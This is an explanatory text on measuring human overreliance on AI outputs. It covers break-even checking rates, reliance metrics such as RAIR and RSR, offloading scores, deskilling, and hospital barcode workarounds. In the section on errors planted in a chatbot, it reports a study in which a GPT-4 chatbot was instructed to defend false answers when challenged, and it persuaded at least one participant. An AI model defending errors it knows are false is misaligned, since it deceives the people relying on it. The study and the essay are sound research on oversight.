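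Researchers have also worked out optimal attention for more realistic tasks. *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation* (2021) models how a driver shares attention between the road and other tasks, and its predictions fit data from people in a driving simulator. But the model includes the driver's beliefs about risk, so a driver who underestimates the danger could follow the optimal strategy for those beliefs and still look at the road too little.

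### When a check is worth making

For AI outputs that arrive one at a time, the baseline can be much simpler. Suppose checking an output takes 1 minute and always catches any error, while an uncaught error wastes 20 minutes. If the AI is wrong with probability p, a check saves 20p minutes on average, so checking breaks even when 20p = 1, which is an error rate of 5%.

| AI error rate | Average saving from a check | Cost of the check | Net gain |
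|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 minutes | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| 5% | 1 minute | 1 minute | 0 |
| 1% | 0.2 minutes | 1 minute | −0.8 minutes |

Suppose two people each accept 100 outputs without checking any, which saves each of them 100 minutes. One uses an AI that is wrong 30% of the time and can expect to lose 600 minutes to errors. The other uses an AI that is wrong 1% of the time and can expect to lose 20. Their acceptance rates are identical, but not checking is a mistake for the first person, who can expect a net loss of 500 minutes, and sensible for the second, who can expect to save 80.

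The break-even rate changes if checks are imperfect. If a one-minute check catches only half the errors, it is worth making only when the AI is wrong more than 10% of the time. But a ten-second glance that catches one error in five breaks even at about 4%, so glancing can be worthwhile when the one-minute check isn't. An evaluator who counted only the longer checks would miss these useful glances.

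People also have to check outputs to learn the error rate. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time, the chance of 60 correct answers in a row is just under 5% (0.95⁶⁰). A careful newcomer might therefore check about 60 outputs before concluding that the AI is probably better than the break-even rate. An observer who arrived the following week might see her check nothing and call it complacency. She would still have reason to check occasionally, because an update could make the AI worse.

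Sometimes there isn't enough time to make every worthwhile check. The Surfing Complexity blog post *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* points out that engineers couldn't read all the output of Anthropic's AI model Claude even if they worked around the clock. Suppose a worker has one hour to check 100 outputs with a 30% error rate. She can check 60 of them, and the other 40 will contain about 12 errors, which will waste about 240 minutes. All 40 would have been worth checking. She is still an optimal monitor if she spends the hour on the outputs where errors are most likely or most harmful, because the losses come from the decision to allow only an hour.

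### When the cost falls on someone else

So far, the person who skips the check has also been the one who loses time to the error. Suppose instead that an uncaught error takes 2 minutes of the worker's time and 18 of a client's. If the AI is wrong 30% of the time, a check saves the two of them 6 minutes on average, but it saves the worker only 0.6 minutes and takes her 1 minute to do. Her break-even error rate is 50%. If the client lost all 20 minutes, checking would not save her time at any error rate.

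An evaluator must therefore state whose losses the baseline includes. If it includes everyone's, the worker checks too little. But calling her complacent would be misleading, because she may know exactly how often the AI is wrong and have no reason of her own to act on it. Telling her the error rate would then change nothing, whereas making her bear more of the loss might. She could also check too much. If her employer punished an error so severely that it felt like losing 200 minutes, she would have reason to check every output from an AI that was wrong 1% of the time, and the client might pay for all that checking.

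Adding up minutes also assumes that one person's gain can make up for another's loss. That seems reasonable when the loss is a delayed invoice, but a patient whose cancer is missed gains nothing from the minutes a radiologist saved on other scans, and never agreed to the trade. A hospital might reasonably require a check even when the total counts against it. The baseline then rests on a judgment about what people owe one another, and evaluators should say so instead of presenting it as a fact about optimal monitoring.

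### Conduct outside its situation

Ethnographers object more generally that any count of what people do can group together actions with different meanings. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz, borrowing an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, pointed out that a wink and an involuntary twitch can be the same movement of the eyelid. Only someone who understands the situation can tell which it was. An unchecked approval could likewise be a lapse, a favour to a colleague in a hurry, or a sign that someone else has already looked. Lucy Suchman argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that plans don't determine what people do, because people use them as one resource while responding to whatever comes up. Rogers and Ellis (1994), in *Distributed Cognition*, similarly argue that even seemingly individual work often draws on a network of social and organisational factors.

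Critics of human-factors research have applied related ideas to error. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, describes a double bind in which people can go wrong either by following a procedure that needed adapting or by adapting it unsuccessfully. Dekker (2006), in *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners*, disputes the assumption that errors exist "out there" for a good method to discover. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, object to the widespread view of people as components of work systems. A model that reduces an operator to three looking rates is open to that objection.

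A measure only needs to preserve the information used by the claim based on it. Suppose an evaluator reports that 12 of 40 wrong AI answers reached clients without anyone opening the source document. She has to know which answers were wrong and whether anyone opened the document, but not why they didn't. To claim that the staff were careless, she would need to know why, which her count doesn't record. She would also need to know some of the reasons to predict that a reminder would help, since it might work for people who forgot but not for people who had no time.

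This reply only partly answers the objection, because whether an event should be counted at all sometimes depends on the situation. For example, an answer that is wrong for one client may be good enough for another. Evaluators need people who know the setting to help write the rules for such cases.

The double bind is less of a problem if the evaluator sets the baseline in advance. She can then judge a person's checking by the error rate and the costs, and ignore how any one case turned out. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the costs are those in the table, someone who skips a check and misses the one error in a hundred made a sensible decision and was unlucky.

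## Measuring overreliance

Reliance is an action, so an evaluator can observe it more directly than trust or complacency. Overreliance also involves a judgment that the person should have acted differently, and researchers disagree about how to make that judgment. Depending on the definition, the same 200 decisions can have an overreliance rate of 80%, 60% or 17%, or can count as too little reliance on the AI.

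### Related constructs

People can rely on tools they distrust, so it is not enough to measure trust, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Asking people how much they rely on an AI system is also a poor substitute for watching them use it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendations, so they accounted for only about 18% of the variation in that behaviour (0.425²).

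*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) lists automation bias, complacency and cognitive offloading as possible explanations of overreliance. Suppose three people accept the same mistranslation in a contract. Ana noticed that the sentence looked odd but assumed the tool was right, which is automation bias. Ben didn't compare the texts because the tool is usually right, which is complacency if he checks less often than an optimal monitor would. Carla used the tool so that she could think about the negotiation, which is cognitive offloading. Counting accepted errors wouldn't distinguish these cases, though they may need different remedies. For example, a reminder to look for odd sentences wouldn't help Ana, because she had already noticed one.

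Offloading isn't always a mistake. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) quotes Risko and Gilbert's definition of it as using physical action to change the thinking a task requires "so as to reduce cognitive demand", and gives the example of a calendar reminder. Someone who never memorises an appointment relies on her calendar heavily, but not necessarily too much. Complacency doesn't always lead to overreliance either, since a person who checks nothing may happen to work on a day when the AI makes no mistakes.

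### Two hundred decisions

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect recommendations. It also quotes a narrower definition, which adds that the person "would have made a better choice on their own". *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead defines overreliance as following the AI more often than a rational decision-maker would in the same situation.

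Suppose an insurance clerk has to decide whether each of 200 claims is genuine. She gives a first answer, sees an AI's answer, and then gives a final one. She never changes her mind when the AI agrees with her.

| Before the advice | Claims | What the clerk does | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 110 | Keeps her answer | 110 |
| Clerk wrong, AI right | 50 | Switches in 40 | 40 |
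| Clerk right, AI wrong | 20 | Holds firm in 8 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 20 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Total | 200 | | 158 |

Her final accuracy is 158/200, or 79%. Alone, she would have scored 65% (130/200) and the AI 80% (160/200). The AI helped her a lot, but she would have done slightly better by copying its answer every time.

The AI was wrong about 40 claims, and the clerk's final answer matched its wrong answer on 32 of them. She had made the same mistake herself on 20 and switched from a correct answer on 12. Her wrong-advice rate is therefore 32/40, or 80%. Her dropped-answer rate uses the narrower definition, which counts only the claims where she was right at first and the AI was wrong. There were 20 of these, and she switched on 12, so the rate is 60%.

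The wrong-advice rate partly measures how good people are at the task. If the clerk had ignored the AI completely, she would still have agreed with 20 of its 40 wrong answers. Her rate would be 50%, but it would be odd to say she overrelied on advice she never looked at. The rate is still the right measure for an insurer who wants to know how many of the AI's mistakes the clerk fails to correct, because a fraudulent claim costs the same whether the clerk or the AI misjudged it first.

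The dropped-answer rate is better at isolating the AI's influence, but it may miss the effect of reassurance. When the clerk and the AI made the same mistake, the AI's agreement may have stopped her from checking again. To find out, a researcher would need another group of clerks who reconsidered each claim without advice. If they corrected 5 of those 20 mistakes, the dropped-answer rate would have missed 5 errors that the AI helped preserve.

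Guo and colleagues point out that the usual definitions can lead to contradictions. A person who does better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone, seems to rely on it too little. Yet researchers often find in such cases that most of the lost performance comes from accepting wrong advice, which looks like too much reliance. The clerk, for example, made 12 mistakes by switching when she shouldn't have and 10 by not switching when she should have.

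### Three ways to label a decision

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. It finds three views of what that means and sets them out for every combination of first answer, advice and final answer. In the table below, 1 means correct, 0 means incorrect, and the fourth column shows how many of the clerk's decisions fall in each row.

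| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Clerk's decisions | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 40 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
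| 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 110 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view, which yields the wrong-advice rate, uses only the advice and the final answer, so researchers can use it even if they never asked for a first answer. The appropriateness view, which yields the dropped-answer rate, excludes cases in which the person and the AI were both right or both wrong at the start. Ten of the 22 experiments used each view.

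The other two experiments used the dominance view, which concerns how much the technology sways people, for better or worse. Its vocabulary is confusing because it labels the clerk's best use of the AI, when she corrected 40 of her own mistakes, "beneficial overreliance". Someone who read only that she overrelied in 52 decisions would be misled about how well she used the AI. The view's advantage is that it covers all eight combinations, including the reassurance cases that the appropriateness view leaves out.

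Raees and Papangelis also list formulas in an appendix, where they divide the number of dropped correct answers by the number of initial disagreements. For the clerk this gives 12/70, or 17%. On the traditional view, their own table would count 32 of her decisions as overreliance, so two readers of the same review could report very different results. The 17% is also hard to interpret because the AI was right in 50 of the 70 disagreements. If it had been right in 180 disagreements instead of 50, the rate would have fallen to 12/200, or 6%, even though the clerk had treated wrong advice the same way.

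The appropriateness view also excludes some reliance on bad advice when a question has more than two possible answers. On a multiple-choice test, a person may choose B and the AI may choose C when the answer is A. If she switches to C, she has clearly relied on bad advice. The wrong-advice rate includes this case, but the appropriateness view excludes it because her first answer was also wrong.

### Two ratios instead of one

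Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed the two ratios behind the appropriateness view. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out which cases go into each. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right:

RAIR = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice = 40/50 = 0.80.

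Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong:

RSR = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice = 8/20 = 0.40.

The dropped-answer rate is 1 − RSR. A perfect score on both ratios would mean the clerk always recognised who was right. Copying the AI every time would give her a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and always ignoring it would give her the reverse.

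When the clerk disagreed with the advice, she followed it 80% of the time if it was right and 60% of the time if it was wrong. The difference, 20 percentage points, is a simple indicator of how well she told right advice from wrong. It equals RAIR + RSR − 1 and would be zero for someone who decided by tossing a coin.

Reporting only one of the ratios can easily mislead. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples raised RAIR by 0.3% to 32.9% (99% confidence interval) compared with explanations based on features of the case. But they also lowered RSR by 1.0% to 24.6% (95% confidence interval) compared with no explanation. The intervals are wide and the comparisons differ, so we can't add the effects together. Still, the results suggest that the examples made people more willing to follow the AI whether or not it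 was right.

Overall accuracy can hide such a change. For the clerk's 200 claims,

correct answers = 110 + 50 × RAIR + 20 × RSR.

An explanation that raised her RAIR by 0.10 and lowered her RSR by 0.20 would add five correct answers and remove four, so her accuracy would rise slightly. But she would give up 16 of her 20 correct answers instead of 12. If those 16 were large frauds, the insurer would be worse off.

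In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

RSR is usually the less precise ratio because a useful AI is rarely wrong when the person is right. With 20 such cases, a 95% confidence interval for the clerk's RSR runs from about 0.22 to 0.61. If the AI had been wrong half as often, an evaluator would have needed roughly 400 claims to reach even that precision. This is one reason to seed errors.

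Both ratios also require people to answer before they see the AI's advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected such an answer in at least some conditions. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) limits its measures to cases where the first answer differs from the AI's, since agreement doesn't clearly show that anyone relied on the AI. But people who have just committed to an answer may be less willing to copy the AI than people who see its suggestion first. The radiologists at Urbanside formed their own view first, so the procedure suits them better than a developer whose editor completes a line before she has thought about it.

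### Following too often, or at the wrong times

The clerk followed the AI in 52 of the 70 disagreements, or 74%, which Guo and colleagues call her reliance level. They then ask how much she lost by following the AI too often or too seldom (the reliance loss) and how much she lost by following it on the wrong claims (the discrimination loss).

To separate them, Guo and colleagues compare four scores:

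- R₀, the baseline, is the better of always following the AI and always following the person.
- R, the benchmark, is the expected score of a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and chooses between the answers.
- Rᵐ is the best expected score that a rational decision-maker could get if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- B is the real person's score.

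The gap between R and R₀ is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sets of answers. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for both losses:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀).

Suppose that every file contains enough evidence to show a perfectly rational clerk whether the AI is right. She follows the AI only in the 50 disagreements where it is right, so R is 180/200, or 90%. R₀ is 80%, the AI's own score. If she had to follow the AI 52 times, as the real clerk does, she would make two extra mistakes, so Rᵐ is 89%. The real clerk's B is 79%, so her reliance loss is 1/10, or 0.1, and her discrimination loss is 10/10, or 1.0. She follows the AI slightly too often (74% of disagreements instead of 71%), but nearly all of her loss comes from choosing the wrong claims, so telling her to rely on the AI less would hardly help.

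This result depends heavily on the assumption about the files. Suppose instead that they contain no useful evidence beyond whatever made the clerk switch or hold firm. When she held firm, the AI was right 10 times out of 18. A rational clerk with the same evidence would therefore have followed it in all 70 disagreements and scored 80%. Now the real clerk relies on the AI too little, and her whole loss is a single percentage point, all of it from misplaced reliance. (The losses have to stay in percentage points here, because R and R₀ are equal and the formulas would divide by zero.)

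So the same behaviour can count as slight overreliance with very poor discrimination, or as underreliance with no discrimination loss. Evaluators rarely know how much evidence a case contains, so Guo and colleagues estimate two limits. For the upper limit, they assume that the details of each case reveal the correct answer. For the lower limit, they group similar cases and test on separate data whether the groups help to predict who is right. They mainly report the upper limit, which tends to make discrimination look worse, but say that the lower limit supports the same conclusions.

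Guo and colleagues used their method to reanalyse an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from the US law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations didn't improve people's results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance was the reason. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more often than a rational decision-maker would, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. This suggests that designers should help people recognise the AI's mistakes instead of trying to lower their trust in general.

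They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' answers. High reliance on the AI would therefore be sensible in that experiment, and is little evidence of how people behave when their own judgment could improve the decision.

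The framework measures overreliance directly if one accepts its benchmark. But its score depends only on the decisions and, unlike the baseline for optimal checking, doesn't account for the time spent on them. A clerk who misses subtle evidence because finding it would take two hours per claim has a discrimination loss, even though she may be doing her job well.

### Errors planted in a chatbot

People who use a chatbot often have no first answer to compare with a final one. Someone planning a holiday, for example, may ask ten questions, copy two paragraphs, and change her mind about where to go. Liu and colleagues therefore planted errors in a chatbot's answers and looked for their effects on people's finished work. The 77 participants came from two universities, had an average age of 22, and had 15 minutes for each task.

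In one task, participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon and in a desert, using the chatbot for only one of the two scenarios. They also summarised a 700-word scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted 11 errors in the chatbot's account of the article and 20 in its travel advice, such as wrong admission prices. They instructed the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, to defend its errors if anyone challenged them.

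For the article and the trip, the overreliance score was the number of planted errors in a participant's finished work divided by the number planted. This is similar to the wrong-advice rate, but it also depends on how much people write. Someone who lists four attractions without checking any, and gets a false detail for each, scores 4/20, or 20%. Someone who lists 16 and corrects half the false details scores 8/20, or 40%, despite being more careful. Dividing by the number of errors each person saw would avoid this problem.

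For the survival task, Liu and colleagues subtracted each person's unaided error score from their error score with the chatbot, then rescaled the differences so that the lowest in the group became 0 and the highest became 1. Someone who scored 0 may therefore still have overrelied, and one extreme participant could change everybody else's score. The rankings with and without the chatbot also concerned different places. Liu and colleagues varied the order and combination of tasks, which helps with group averages, but a person who knows a lot about deserts could still get a misleading individual score.

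Despite these flaws, the scores measure overreliance, because they record whether wrong advice affected the work. The study's main contribution is a set of behaviours that go with high or low scores. A browser extension recorded every click, scroll, copy, paste and keypress. The researchers cut the recordings into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used an algorithm to group similar ones. They found 154 groups and kept the 54 whose scores were consistent between the data used to find them and the held-out test data. Eighteen of these had especially high or low overreliance scores.

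Five patterns emerged from the analysis:

- While planning the trip, people with high scores copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People with low scores did so one to three times and often edited what they had pasted.
- People with low scores spent time reading the instructions or the article at the start, before turning to the chatbot.
- In the survival task, people with high scores went back to the chatbot for each item they ranked, while people with low scores read its answer and then completed the ranking themselves.
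- When summarising the article, people with high scores scrolled quickly to an obvious place and moved large blocks of text. People with low scores edited particular words.
- Some people with high scores paused for a long time in the survival task and then wrote and rewrote a question to the chatbot.

These behaviours are correlates of overreliance. A person who pastes a whole paragraph may check it afterwards, and someone who edits every sentence may improve the style but leave the false price in place. Each window was also assigned the participant's score for the whole task, so the data don't show whether the participant was accepting an error during that window. None of the patterns appeared in all three tasks.

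The long pauses are the most useful warning for evaluators. One participant in this group asked the chatbot for an answer, argued with it, and reported that "it convinced me". Others asked sensible questions, such as why salt tablets would be useful. An evaluator who treated follow-up questions as a sign of checking would have classed these people as careful, even though they checked only with the chatbot that had made the error.

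Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit, low motivation or lack of knowledge could also explain the patterns. They had told participants to use the chatbot and warned that they might lose pay if they didn't take part seriously, so some may have copied out of obedience. They also say they don't have enough data to build a model that predicts overreliance, but they suggest that software could respond to the patterns, for instance by limiting how fast people can scroll. This seems premature, since a limit would also slow down people who scroll quickly because they have already read the page.

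### Steps that the AI saves

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure how much of the work a person hands over. Software records the person's screen, clicks and keystrokes, and language models turn the recording into a list of n steps. Another prompt asks a model to replace each AI-assisted step with the steps that an average person would have needed without AI. This gives a longer, imaginary list of m steps, and

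offloading score = (m − n) / m.

Suppose a developer builds a login page in 10 steps, two of them with AI. If the model estimates that those two would have taken seven steps by hand, the imaginary list without AI has 15 steps. By that estimate, the AI saved five of the 15 steps, so the score is 5/15, or 0.33.

To test the measure, Padmakumar and colleagues hired 40 experienced freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. Earlier research had found that people rely on tools more when short of time, so a valid measure should give the one-hour group higher scores. It did, with a mean of 0.451 for the one-hour group and 0.308 for the four-hour group (p = 0.018). A score of 0.451 implies that the work would have taken about 1.8 times as many steps without AI, and 0.308 implies about 1.4 times as many.

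More familiar measures didn't separate the groups as clearly. The fraction of the code that came from AI was 0.152 in the one-hour group and 0.052 in the four-hour group, but it varied so much between people that the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.072). Ratings of mental effort were almost the same in both groups. With only 40 developers, though, the gap between p-values of 0.018 and 0.072 is weak evidence that one measure is better than the other.

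A simpler measure, the share of steps in which developers used AI, also differed between the groups. It was 16.4% in the one-hour group and 9.7% in the four-hour group (p = 0.03). Researchers can calculate this share without having to estimate how developers would have worked on their own. The offloading score might still be more informative, because one AI step can save 2 other steps or 20, but the experiment doesn't show that the extra information justifies the extra assumptions.

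The score depends on considerable assumptions, although human judges rated over 85% of a sample of the imaginary steps as plausible. Every step counts equally, whether it involves choosing a database or renaming a file. The score is also based on an average person, so an expert and a beginner who delegate the same feature get the same score, although the expert could have built it in five minutes and the beginner perhaps not at all.

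The offloading score measures reliance, but its formula includes no threshold for overreliance. To identify overreliance, Padmakumar and colleagues combined the score with a test of how well developers understood what they had built. Each developer answered ten questions, and a language model graded the answers from 0 to 1. The researchers treated an average below 0.33 as too little understanding.

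Across all the developers, the correlation between offloading and understanding was −0.145, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. It strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers left out 11 developers, about 30% of the total, who had offloaded a lot and still understood their code. Leaving out people who contradict a relationship will almost always make it look stronger. Five of the 11 said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described planning with the model back and forth. An evaluator who used the remaining developers to set a limit for overreliance would wrongly flag some of those who were learning the most.

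The time limits may also explain some of the correlation, because developers with four hours had more time to get to know their code and less reason to delegate. The evidence therefore supports treating the offloading score as a measure of reliance and, at best, as a weak correlate of overreliance in the sense of losing track of one's own code.

### Dependence over months

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, a failure of judgment in a particular instance, from overdependence, a pattern of using AI in place of one's own judgment and learning. Either can occur without the other. A translator who uses an excellent AI tool for everything may never accept an error but gradually lose the ability to translate alone, while a colleague who uses it once a month may accept a serious error without becoming dependent.

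The usual measures can miss this loss of skill. Suppose the insurance clerk uses the AI every day for a year and then repeats the test. The AI is still wrong about 40 claims, but her first answer is now right for only 10 of them instead of 20. She keeps four of those correct answers, so her RSR is still 0.40 and her dropped-answer rate is still 60%. But the number of AI errors she fails to catch has risen from 32 to 36, because she starts with fewer correct answers. The wrong-advice rate would rise to 90%, but that rate alone couldn't show whether she had become less skilled or more deferential. Her first answers would show which, so there is good reason to keep collecting them.

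Most of the evidence so far covers shorter periods. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI help did worse on a quiz afterwards, especially if they had delegated writing the code. In three experiments with 172 people each, Grinschgl and colleagues similarly found that offloading improved immediate performance but worsened performance on a surprise memory test. These studies show that people learn less when a tool does the work, but not that they lose skills they already have, which is what deskilling usually means. Dahmani and Bohbot came closer to showing deskilling when they linked habitual use of satellite navigation to worse spatial memory, but they studied a different technology.

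Ibrahim and colleagues accept that there is little direct evidence of widespread harm from overreliance on language models, and attribute this partly to a lack of suitable measures. That explanation is fair, but we don't know what better measures would find. Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking how people's use changes over a conversation, how often they verify answers, and whether, days or weeks later, they have achieved their goals. Later outcomes would be especially useful for evaluating personal advice, which often has no correct answer to compare it with.

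Their outcome-based definition needs some revision, however, because it counts a person as overreliant if she relied on the model and didn't get the outcome she wanted. By this standard, someone who follows the model's sound advice to apply for a job and loses out to a better candidate has overrelied. The definition of underreliance is stricter, because it requires that relying on the model would have led to success. Overreliance could have a similar condition, that the person would have done better by relying on the model less. This would exclude the unlucky applicant, but evaluators would again need to know what would have happened otherwise, which they can estimate only by comparing groups of people.

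For deskilling, that comparison could be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly vary how much AI help people get for several months and test everyone without AI before and after. A fall in unaided performance would show a loss of skill, and people would then have to decide whether it matters. Ibrahim and colleagues think that losing speed at mental arithmetic is a minor concern because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. They worry more about critical reasoning and judgment, which people need in order to notice when a language model is wrong.

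## Measuring workarounds by people

To call something a workaround, an evaluator needs to know the procedure and what got in the way of it. Researchers have pursued this furthest in hospitals where nurses scan barcodes before giving patients their medicines. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the packet, and software compares both with the prescription and raises an alert if they don't match. Nurses often skip these scans or fake them. Researchers first described how nurses do this, then built a checklist for observers. They also wrote questionnaires for the nurses.

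### What counts as a workaround

Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013), in *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, reviewed 58 studies and found that only 17 defined "workaround". Kobayashi and colleagues (2005) defined workarounds as "informal temporary practices for handling exceptions to normal workflow". Alter (2014), in *Theory of Workarounds*, objects that a workaround can last a long time and can be a response to the normal workflow itself. Alter's definition covers any goal-driven change people make to their way of working to get past something they see as an obstacle. The obstacle may be a broken machine, an established practice or a manager's expectation, and the goal may be the organisation's or the worker's own.

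Debono and colleagues set two conditions for a workaround. The behaviour may differ from what the organisation prescribed or intended, and it gets around a real or perceived hindrance so that the person can reach a goal or reach it more easily.

Suppose a nurse gives a patient a tablet without scanning it. Whether this is a workaround depends on the reason and on the definition.

| Why she didn't scan | Kobayashi and colleagues | Alter | Debono and colleagues |
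|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner was broken, so she carried on without it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The scanner was broken, so she followed the ward's written backup procedure | No | No | No |
| She forgot | No | No | No |
| Scanning is slow, so she never does it | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| The ward has officially dropped the scan for this medicine | No | No | No |

Under all three definitions, the nurse who carries on without the broken scanner is using a workaround, even if the patient needed the tablet urgently and she was right to give it. But if the ward has a written backup procedure and she follows it, she is not using a workaround, although she may do exactly the same thing at the bedside. An observer therefore has to read the ward's rules to classify what she did.

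The nurse who forgot made an error, because she wasn't pursuing a goal or getting past an obstacle. Rule violations overlap with workarounds, but a nurse can break a rule when nothing is in her way, or work around an obstacle that no rule covers. A ward that formally drops a scan has made a redesign, which may or may not be an improvement.

Sabotage is harder to separate from workarounds. Debono and colleagues left out studies of malicious violations. Alter excludes sabotage by outsiders but allows that an insider's workaround may be fraudulent. He also accepts that the line is sometimes unclear.

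Some of the definitions that Debono and colleagues found describe workarounds as unsafe. A researcher who used one of these couldn't test whether workarounds are unsafe, because only unsafe ones would count as workarounds.

### Fifteen types and 31 causes

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched and interviewed nurses, sat in on staff meetings, took part in a formal analysis of how the process could fail, and reviewed a month of software logs. They found 15 types of workaround. Some nurses turned off the alarms to avoid waking patients. Others scanned spare copies of patients' barcodes instead of the wristbands, keeping the copies on doorjambs, carts, clipboards or their belts.

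Koppel and colleagues also listed 31 probable causes, including dead batteries, chewed wristbands and computer carts too big to fit through the door. Some barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan. The researchers kept causes separate from types because the links between them are complicated. For example, they connected giving a medicine without scanning it to 19 of the 31 causes, so a manager who knew only that nurses weren't scanning would have little idea whether to buy batteries or hire staff.

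Nurses overrode the software for 10.3% of the 307,698 doses in the logs, and had to give a reason each time. But for more than three-quarters of these overrides, the only reason given was that the barcode wouldn't scan, which could mean a bad barcode or a bad scanner. The logs also provided evidence of only three of the 15 types of workaround. For example, if a nurse scans a spare barcode on a doorjamb, the log entry looks the same as one for a proper check.

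The order of events can also be invisible. Lichtner and Dowding, in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration*, point out that the system can prevent errors only if the nurse completes every check before giving the medicine. If she scans the empty packet afterwards, the record shows that she complied even though the patient had already taken the tablet.

This catalogue gave later researchers a list of things to look for. It didn't show how common any of them were, and Koppel and colleagues warn against reading the override figures that way. They also suspect they missed some workarounds that the hospitals had come to regard as good practice.

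### A checklist in four hospitals

In *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2017) published a plan for counting workarounds in four Dutch hospitals. They adapted Koppel and colleagues' list into a classification with six categories. They quoted Kobayashi and colleagues' definition but counted any departure from the ward's protocols as a workaround, leaving out the words "informal", "temporary" and "exceptions". An observer can apply this simpler rule by comparing notes from the round with a written procedure, without guessing what a nurse was thinking.

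The simpler rule also counts some mistakes as workarounds. One of the plan's examples is a distracted nurse who forgets a patient or gives a medicine twice, which is a mistake by Alter's definition.

The count also depends on each hospital's written procedures. One of the four hospitals told nurses to leave a sleeping patient's medicine at the bedside and register it as given. Two others told nurses not to give or register it, and the fourth had no instruction. Koppel and colleagues list recording a dose before the patient takes it as a workaround, but a nurse who did this at the first hospital would have been following the rules. A hospital could therefore lower its workaround rate by rewriting its procedures, without nurses changing what they do.

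The observers were three pharmacy students, who had to pass an exam and spend a week on pilot observations. They joined nurses on their rounds, supposedly to monitor how well the medicine distribution system worked. The nurses had agreed to be observed but didn't know exactly what the students were recording. An ethics committee approved this mild deception, which gave nurses less reason to scan more carefully than usual. Koppel and colleagues had told nurses they were studying how staff give medicines, and thought this would, if anything, make the nurses follow the rules more closely.

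In the main results, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018), in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, reported workarounds in 66% of 5,793 doses for 1,230 patients. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) used the same data but reported workarounds in 3,633 doses, or 62.7%. Both figures are far above the 8% the team had assumed when calculating how many doses to observe. A detailed catalogue of workarounds had existed for years, but it was little help in predicting how many they would see.

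In 36% of doses with a workaround, the problem was procedural, such as the nurse not scanning anything. In another 28%, the problem was with scanning the patient, who often had no wristband.

Doses with a workaround were also more likely to involve a medication error, with an adjusted odds ratio of 3.06 (95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). If p₁ is the error rate with a workaround and p₀ the rate without one,

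odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)].

An odds ratio of 3 means that the odds of an error are three times as high, not that errors are three times as common. If 10% of doses without a workaround involved an error, the odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 3.06 gives 0.34 for doses with a workaround, which is an error rate of about 25%.

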